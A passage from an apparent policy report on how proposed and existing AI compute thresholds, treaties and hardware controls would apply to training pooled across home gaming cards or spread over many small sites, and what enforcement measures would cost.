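The proposal sets the ban at 1e24 FLOP because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous. This is slightly below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, which the proposal describes as near the state of the art in August 2025. The limit is also set below the level at which the proposal predicts danger with current methods, to leave a margin because training methods keep improving.

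The lower limit for post-training covers models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 1e24 FLOP and had released the parameters of many of them. Governments can't stop people from using the released models, but Scher and colleagues think governments could prevent large modifications to them.

The two smallest limits in the draft were set partly to spare hobbyists. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that much hardware. At 8 bits and 50% utilisation, the chips would need about a week to reach 1e22 FLOP and two years to reach 1e24. A hobbyist training a small model would therefore not pass the monitoring threshold by accident, and a banned run carried out secretly on 16 H100s would take a long time. A lower hardware limit would affect more ordinary owners and be harder to enforce.

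For pools, though, the draft's definition of a chip cluster defeats this purpose. It covers chips in one place, chips with links of more than 25 gigabits per second between machines, and chips "networked to perform workloads together". Home connections are too slow for the second condition, but the third has no minimum speed and describes a pool exactly. About 400 average gaming cards match the peak speed of 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues also included a memory limit of 1,280 GB to prevent scattered training, which 54 cards with 24 GB each would exceed.

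Governments would have to make sure that every such cluster is in a declared facility open to inspectors, which is hardly possible for cards in 54 homes. The group would break the rule even if its model took far less than 1e22 FLOP and each member owned only one card, which the treaty would let them use separately. The draft describes its numbers as guesses that need more study, so negotiators could add an exemption for small pools.

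### Where the runs and pools fall

The table compares the completed runs and the pools from the earlier estimates on one scale. The second column uses the earlier central assumptions for an average gaming card.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Cards needed for 100 days | Rules that apply above it | Runs and pools between this threshold and the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e22 | 240 | Monitoring (Scher and colleagues) | Pluralis-8B, INTELLECT-1 |
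| 1e23 | 2,400 | EU duties for general-purpose models; post-training ban (Scher and colleagues) | Consilience 40B, Covenant-72B, Salad's daily fleet |
| 1e24 | 24,000 | Training ban (Scher and colleagues) | Folding@home's peak with the hardware of 2020; 40,000 large-memory cards |
| 1e25 | 240,000 | EU systemic-risk duties; ban (Al Ramiah and colleagues); licence (Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre) | Folding@home's peak with today's cards; Pearl's network; 1% of gaming cards |
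| 1e26 | 2.4 million | SB 53, RAISE Act | 10% of gaming cards |
| 1e27 | 24 million | Ban (Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre) | None |

Training Covenant-72B took 4.8e23 FLOP, about half the limit in the strictest proposed ban and a twentieth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The run would have needed more than 200 times as much compute to come under SB 53. Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, it would have needed written approval from American and Chinese inspectors "physically present at the training facility", but it had no single facility.

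The positions in the table use compute before the distribution penalty, because the thresholds are set in training operations, regardless of how well the model learned from them. A pool would therefore reach a threshold with a weaker model than a data centre would. With today's cards, a pool of Folding@home's peak size would exceed the EU's systemic-risk threshold, but its model would probably be weaker than DeepSeek-V3, which is well below the threshold.

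A provider can seek an exemption from the EU duties by notifying the Commission and arguing, with test results or forecasts, that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones. A pool that lost nine tenths of its compute to the penalty would have a strong case, especially since the Commission compares a model with the best ones at the time. However, the provider has to supply the evidence, and the duties apply while the Commission considers it. The Commission can also designate a model below 1e25 FLOP as a systemic risk if its abilities or impact justify it.

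If regulators counted the work a pool discards (late updates, interrupted rounds and duplicate checks), the totals above would rise by about a third. Only Salad's fleet would then cross another threshold, the proposed ban at 1e24 FLOP. For the EU's thresholds, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) reports that providers may leave out failed experiments and recalculating activations, which home cards must do to save memory. They must count the computing used to generate synthetic training data, even data they discard. This probably includes the answers that scattered computers generate for reinforcement learning.

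Improving an existing model triggers fewer EU duties than training a new one. Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1-405B, that would be about 1.3e25 FLOP, which is slightly beyond what 280,000 of today's average cards could perform in 100 days. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues is much stricter, limiting post-training to 1e23 FLOP, about an eighth of what Salad's daily fleet could do in 100 days.

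The hardware limits in the other two proposals would apply to a pool only if it counted as one installation. Pearl's miners had a combined peak of about 2.3e19 FLOP/s, which is above the level that Miotti and colleagues would ban but below Aguirre's limit.

### Who counts as the developer

Each card in these pools would contribute about 4e19 FLOP in 100 days, or 1/240 of the lowest threshold in the table. The thresholds apply to the whole model, so dividing the work among many owners doesn't exempt it. But it may be unclear who in a pool has to write the documentation, test the model and report incidents.

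The AI Act defines a provider as a person, public authority or "other body" that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Giving the model away counts as placing it on the market if it happens in the course of a commercial activity. In joint projects, the provider is typically the coordinator but may be the consortium itself, according to Freshfields' summary of the guidelines. This depends on the facts and the contracts between the members, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

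#### A company that coordinates and releases the model

So far, a company has usually organised the run, and the law is fairly clear in that case. Pluralis and Prime Intellect organised their runs and released the results under their own names, so each would be the provider of its model. The owners of the graphics cards have much the same role as a cloud company that rents out chips. SB 53 defines the developer as whoever trained the model or started its training, which also suggests that the company is the developer.

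Such a company can also easily calculate its training compute, because it knows the model's parameter count and how much text it handed out. Forecasting the total is harder, because an open pool's compute depends on how many people join. The AI Act assumes that developers allocate their computing power in advance and so know before training whether they will pass 1e25 FLOP. The European Commission expects providers who start below the threshold to keep track of their compute, so a company whose pool suddenly grew enough to take the run past the threshold would have to notify the Commission mid-run.

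Pluralis plans to keep any single party from holding the complete model. Such a model wouldn't qualify for the open-source exemption, which requires public parameters.

#### A foundation or a token network

A foundation that pays for the software, chooses the training data and publishes the model is easy to recognise as a coordinator. It might argue that it isn't engaged in commercial activity, particularly if volunteers do all the work and the model is free. That would be harder to argue if the foundation's coins rise in value when the model succeeds.

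In a token network, several groups may share the coordinator's role. Some people write the software, others check updates, and coin holders may vote on what to fund. Membership can also change during a project, as it has on Bittensor. The guidelines' two candidates, the coordinator and the consortium, fit poorly here because a token network may have several coordinators and no contract naming its members.

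The $500 million revenue test in the American laws is also hard to apply to a pooled run. At the rate of late May 2026, Pearl's payments to miners would come to almost $600 million a year. A training network that paid out that much would be spending on the scale of a large developer, but the money would go to thousands of separate owners. Unless a court or regulator treated the owners as one business, the network could train a model above 1e26 FLOP and have only the lighter duties.

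#### A protocol with no legal person

In the most difficult case, the participants' computers coordinate the run among themselves, with no company or foundation in charge. Kryś and colleagues warn that such a network might have "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". No large run has worked this way.

The words "other body" could cover an informal group, but a group without officers or a bank account can't easily sign a notification or pay a fine. Regulators might look instead at the person who uploads the finished model. That person may have trained a tiny part of it, or none, and may not have released it under their own name. Under the guidelines, a website that hosts a model doesn't become its provider, so the download site isn't responsible either. SB 53 might apply to whoever started the run, but only if that person used or intended to use enough computing power to pass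 the threshold.

A company that builds the model into a product is easier to find. Under the guidelines, that company becomes the provider if it brings the model to the EU in its own product and the original developer has clearly excluded use there. A protocol's licence could include such an exclusion. Without one, the guidelines place the duties on the original developer but don't cover cases where nobody fits that description. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

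The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues largely avoids this problem because its obligations fall on governments. Each country would have to prevent everyone in its territory from conducting a banned run, whether or not the run had an identifiable developer. It would also have to treat any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to create superintelligence. For a pool of gaming cards, governments would have to act against the cards' owners, most of whom would only have installed a program and left their computers on.

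## Whether pooled compute would weaken enforcement

A threshold is useful only if a government can detect when a training run crosses it. Pools of home computers would make that harder because they have no large building to notice. However, they have to recruit in public and are still far behind the frontier. A well-funded developer who spreads data-centre chips over many small sites would be a bigger problem. Governments could respond by tracking AI chips, but tracking gaming cards too would affect millions of people who have nothing to do with AI training.

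### The case for controlling hardware

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but computing power comes from physical chips that an inspector can count. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, therefore consider computing power the easiest of the three to control.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) makes a well-known case for this approach, called compute governance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) restates the case in terms of three properties of compute. It is detectable because large training runs need sites that use a lot of electricity. It is excludable because governments can deny people advanced chips through export controls and licences. It is quantifiable because developers can count the operations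 in a run, and the total is a rough guide to what the model can do.

The small number of suppliers also makes enforcement easier. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of those chips. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that AI chips need, and only three companies make their high-bandwidth memory. Governments could therefore track each new AI chip from the factory to a data centre or, in an extreme case, halt production.

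### What a pool of gaming cards changes

Pooled compute would weaken detection more than any other part of enforcement. A pool of 1.5 million gaming cards, 1% of the world's total, would draw about 270 megawatts on average if each computer used 300 watts for 60% of the day. A data centre that used this much power would be visible in satellite images and building permits, but the pool would spread it across homes that each used about as much electricity as a keen gamer's.

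Even data centres have not all been found. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has located sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing power, although it looked only for large ones. They conclude that finding hidden hardware is the first part of enforcement to fail as sites get smaller. Their analysis leaves out gaming cards, but the same reasoning applies even more strongly to home computers.

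Electricity records are a crude tool in any case. They can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published figures on how often they would cause false alarms.

It is too late to deny people access to the 150 million gaming cards already in use, and American export controls focus on data-centre chips. In 2024, high-end gaming cards needed a licence for export to China but qualified for a special exception, according to *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a report by the think tank IAPS. The report estimated that a well-funded Chinese effort could acquire hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years, enough to repeat GPT-4's training quickly but not to keep up with the frontier. This assumes that the buyer puts the cards in data centres, and the same cards in homes would achieve much less.

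Counting FLOP is no harder in a pool than in a data centre, because the total depends on the size of the model and the amount of text. Ansari points out that existing rules in the EU, the United States and Britain rely on developers' self-reported figures, which cannot be independently checked. An open pool might be easier to check than a company, since its participants usually know the model's size and how much text their own machines process. However, FLOP counts are a less reliable guide to ability for models trained in a pool, because these models learn less from each operation.

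Gaming cards come from almost as few manufacturers as AI chips, so governments could in principle control future production. But gaming cards don't use high-bandwidth memory or TSMC's advanced packaging, two bottlenecks that governments could use to control AI chip production. Manufacturers also shipped 44 million desktop cards in 2025, and owners can resell them to anyone.

### Spread, shutdown and responsibility

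Kryś and colleagues worry that pooled training could spread dangerous abilities to many more people. A wider range of groups could train capable models, perhaps with gaming graphics cards. The post-training that unlocks further abilities is also well suited to slow connections. They think this risk would matter most if the companies that now give models away stopped doing so.

So far, pools have added little to the models anyone can already download. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the best-known start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million by mid-2025, with the goal of matching OpenAI's o3 by the end of that year. In March 2026, even Covenant-72B was still about three years behind the frontier. Kryś and colleagues also cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the finished model it was based on, but it is unclear whether training on scattered computers was the cause.

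Another worry is that nobody could switch off a pooled model in an emergency. A data centre can be shut down through its owner or its power supply. Even when anyone can download a model, running it for large numbers of users takes specialised chips, most of them in large clusters where governments can intervene. A peer-to-peer network, in which the participants' machines coordinate among themselves, might train and run a model without giving governments any such place to intervene. According to Kryś and colleagues, the people building these networks recognise this "no off-switch" problem but have no clear solution. Regulators would also have no obvious person to hold responsible.

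They take no position on whether pooled training is good or bad overall. It could reduce the power of a few large companies and let people contribute private data, such as recordings from their cars, without handing it over. They suggest that governments may not need to intervene if pools stay far behind the frontier and defences against misuse improve.

### How long an open pool stays controllable

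A pool of strangers can't stay secret, because it has to recruit publicly. Officials could read the same announcements as the card owners, and could even join the pool.

Publicity doesn't give a government the power to stop a run, though. If the organisers live in a country that tolerates the project, other governments can act only against participants on their own territory. A company whose software is already on millions of computers would need less publicity. Microsoft's patent describes a system that could work this way, with the owners' consent. Such a company is easy to identify and regulate, however.

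Every large run so far has also needed a coordinator and a source for its software. Pluralis, for example, could have ended its run at any time by switching off its own machines. A fully peer-to-peer protocol would remove this weakness, but no large run has used one. Shutting down the original source wouldn't remove existing copies of free software, so somebody else could restart a run. They would, however, have to persuade the card owners to return.

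Kryś and colleagues expect leading companies to stay ahead of volunteer pools because the companies can adopt any method that improves training on scattered computers. But if a treaty stopped the largest training runs, the pools could keep improving and close the gap, so their current distance from the frontier would no longer be reassuring.

Better training methods could make a pool much more capable without any new cards. After the distribution penalty, the 1% pool delivers the equivalent of 4.8e24 FLOP on a single site. Better methods currently triple the value of each FLOP every year. After three years at that rate, the same cards could match a run that would take about 1.3e26 FLOP with today's methods, twice the estimate for GPT-5. Rahman assumes that progress in methods would slow to 50% a year under the strictest proposed treaty. The three-year equivalent would then be 1.6e25 FLOP,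 somewhat less than GPT-4's training compute. Both figures assume that the cards can hold a large enough model, which is doubtful.

A lag also gives limited protection against an ability that is dangerous in itself, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If the leading laboratories reach that ability, a pool three years behind them reaches it three years later. Governments could use that time to prepare.

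Reinforcement learning could shorten the lag, because machines can generate answers with little communication. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* says that as this stage grows more important, decentralized training could become more attractive and harder to monitor. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that the effect was highly uncertain. He was much more confident that training a frontier model on ordinary computers over the internet was almost impossible.

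### A developer with many small sites

A company or government could also buy data-centre chips and spread them over many small sites to avoid regulation. It would not need to recruit volunteers or check strangers' work, and it could choose chips with plenty of memory. Such a network would therefore avoid most of the weaknesses of a home pool, and it would be harder to find because it would not attract the same publicity.

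Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), simulated this case and found that such a developer could exceed current and proposed compute thresholds, although it would cost more than using a single data centre. The largest results assume up to 250 times as many copies of the model as the experiments they are extrapolated from.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, think fears that pooled compute would weaken enforcement are overstated. They told the publication Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a frontier model, even across several sites. A government could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers already record how much their customers use. According to the article, connecting many sites would also require conspicuous fibre-optic construction. That last argument is weaker now that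 low-communication training has worked for a 72-billion-parameter model, but chip purchases could still be tracked.

The two sides agree more than it seems, because Rahman also recommends tracking chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips instead of relying on searching for secret data centres, partly because a training run can be split across many sites. They warn that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

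Harack and colleagues deliberately assume a worst case in which developers can train large models across many data centres with almost no loss of efficiency. They still think governments could check compliance with rules on data centres after a few years of serious preparation. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect tracking of new chips to work, even if thresholds fall. Existing chips are harder to track, since hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no publicly known owner.

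Ansari argues that governments can use this approach only while a few companies make all the advanced chips, and that this period may be only slightly longer than the time needed to develop and install the necessary technology.

### When hardware limits reach gamers

Governments could respond to scattered training by lowering the amount of hardware people may own without registering it. MIRI's draft treaty sets the limit at the speed of 16 H100s, and Rahman recommends limiting total memory as well. The table shows how many gaming cards would match 16 H100s in speed and in memory (1,280 GB). Such limits would affect gamers only if the rules counted gaming cards as AI chips, which the draft largely leaves to a technical body to decide.

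| Card | Cards as fast as 16 H100s | Cards with 1,280 GB in total |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4060, 8 GB | 530 | 160 |
| RTX 5070, 12 GB | 260 | 107 |
| RTX 4090, 24 GB | 97 | 54 |
| RTX 5090, 32 GB | 76 | 40 |

A large internet café with 110 RTX 5070s would have more memory than 16 H100s, so a memory limit at that level would require the café to register as an AI facility. The same could happen to an animation studio or a university computer room.

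The cards' measured speed also depends on which 16-bit rate regulators use. One hundred RTX 4090s equal about 17 H100s at the rate that matters for training, and 33 at the highest rate in Nvidia's specifications. Both figures are above the limit, but a regulator who used the higher one would include twice as much gaming hardware as the rule needs to cover.

Harack and colleagues note that including consumer cards would bring "a staggering number of chips" under an agreement. They think these cards are unlikely to play a key role in the largest models but could matter if governments worry about smaller ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by covering only projects that use thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. This protects hobbyists and small firms but also leaves out volunteer pools.

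Lawmakers could exempt gaming cards by name, but the distinction is hard to define in technical terms. IAPS found no definition that chip designers couldn't get around, so it advised the American government to keep asking for now whether a chip is "designed or marketed" for data centres. A simple speed limit would soon cover new gaming cards as they improve, and could even cover ordinary processors. These are starting to exceed the performance limits in American export controls, according to *A Growing Yard*, an article from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

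American politicians have so far been reluctant to apply chip rules to gamers. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that supporters of the Chip Security Act, a bill on monitoring exported chips, emphasise that it targets data-centre chips, not gaming cards.

Manufacturers could instead make gaming cards worse at AI. According to IAPS, Nvidia has already limited the AI performance of some gaming cards, which encourages businesses to buy its more expensive chips. Further limits would also affect people who use their cards to run AI models at home, and would not change the cards already sold.

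### What the proposed measures would cost

#### Registries and memory limits

A chip registry records a unique identifier for each chip and the name of its owner. Harack and colleagues note that the H100 already contains a secret digital key that might serve as an identifier. If inspectors visited only rarely, they might be able to identify chips using photographs and glitter glued to the hardware, which forms a pattern that is hard to copy. Rahman considers registries especially effective against scattered training, because scattered training needs more chips than training at a single site to get the same result.

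A registry of gaming cards would need about 150 million entries, tens of millions of new ones each year, and an update whenever somebody sold a used card. It would give the government a list of expensive equipment in private homes, nearly all of it used for games. Restricting the registry to cards with at least 24 GB of memory, which are the most useful for a pool, would reduce it to about four million entries. That is more realistic but still intrusive, and the number would grow as new cards came with more memory.

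Rahman's proposed memory threshold would require owners to register even slow chips if the chips' total memory was large. This makes sense because memory limits what can be trained across scattered computers. For data centres, the threshold would mainly add paperwork for small operators. Limiting the memory of new gaming cards would be much more disruptive, because video editors and 3D artists also need that memory.

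#### Location checks

Some researchers want chips to prove roughly where they are. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded message, and the delay before the reply limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip whose reply comes back within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 km away. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), such checks would let owners show that their chips had not gone to banned buyers, which could make export controls more precise.

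Scher and Thiergart caution that chips probably need better protection against tampering before anyone can rely on the results. Armed forces may also refuse to reveal where their chips are, although Harack and colleagues think reporting less exact locations could help.

Location checks would achieve very little against a volunteer pool. A gaming card in its owner's home is where it should be, and its location doesn't show what it is calculating. The owner would lose some privacy without helping a regulator find the training run.

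#### Monitoring what chips do

A meter inside each chip could count the chip's operations and stop it when it reached a limit. Ansari cites an estimate that such meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Even if work began now, they would not be widespread enough until between about 2032 and 2034. Many owners keep gaming cards for four to six years, so unmetered cards would stay in use for years after that.

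Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from a computer's activity with 95% accuracy in tests where the operators cooperate. That is far too inaccurate for checking home computers. If the same error rate applied to 150 million gaming computers, the software would wrongly flag about 7.5 million, whereas a well-known volunteer project would have at most about 150,000 participants.

Checks on the customers of cloud companies are less intrusive. Ansari describes a proposal in which each company counts the chip-hours each customer uses and issues a warning as the total approaches a threshold, without looking at the customer's data. This could also work on Vast.ai or Salad, which know what their customers rent. It would not cover volunteers, who have no rental contract. A customer could also avoid the warning by dividing a run among several companies, unless the companies shared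 information.

Rahman expects that limiting internet speeds and monitoring internet traffic would be ineffective. Both would also affect everyone with a broadband connection, so they seem the worst of the proposals.

#### Whistleblowers

Rewards for people who report illegal training would need no new technology and no access to anyone's computer. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. They recommend narrow programmes with private reporting, which would limit the damage from false accusations and leaks. Insiders would have few secrets to report about an open pool, but a developer with many sites would probably need technicians, suppliers and landlords, any of whom might report it.

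#### Rules on release and use

Governments could also regulate who may publish, host or use a model, and pay less attention to how it was trained. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, predicts that "any single point of control will be circumvented". It recommends combining export controls with other measures, including compute thresholds and controls on access to running models. It is much more sceptical than Heim and Pilz, who think existing methods of tracking computing power are adequate for now.

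Rules on use would apply equally to a model trained on pooled computers and one trained in a data centre. For example, a government could require large cloud companies to test any model before running it for the public, regardless of who trained it. Harack and colleagues discuss a stricter rule under which regulated chips could run only models with a verified origin. They doubt this would be practical, because so many people already use open models.

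Such rules would mainly burden companies that host models and developers who publish them for free. They would have little effect on private use, because most of the models trained over the internet so far are small enough to run on a single high-end gaming card, so their users don't need a cloud company.
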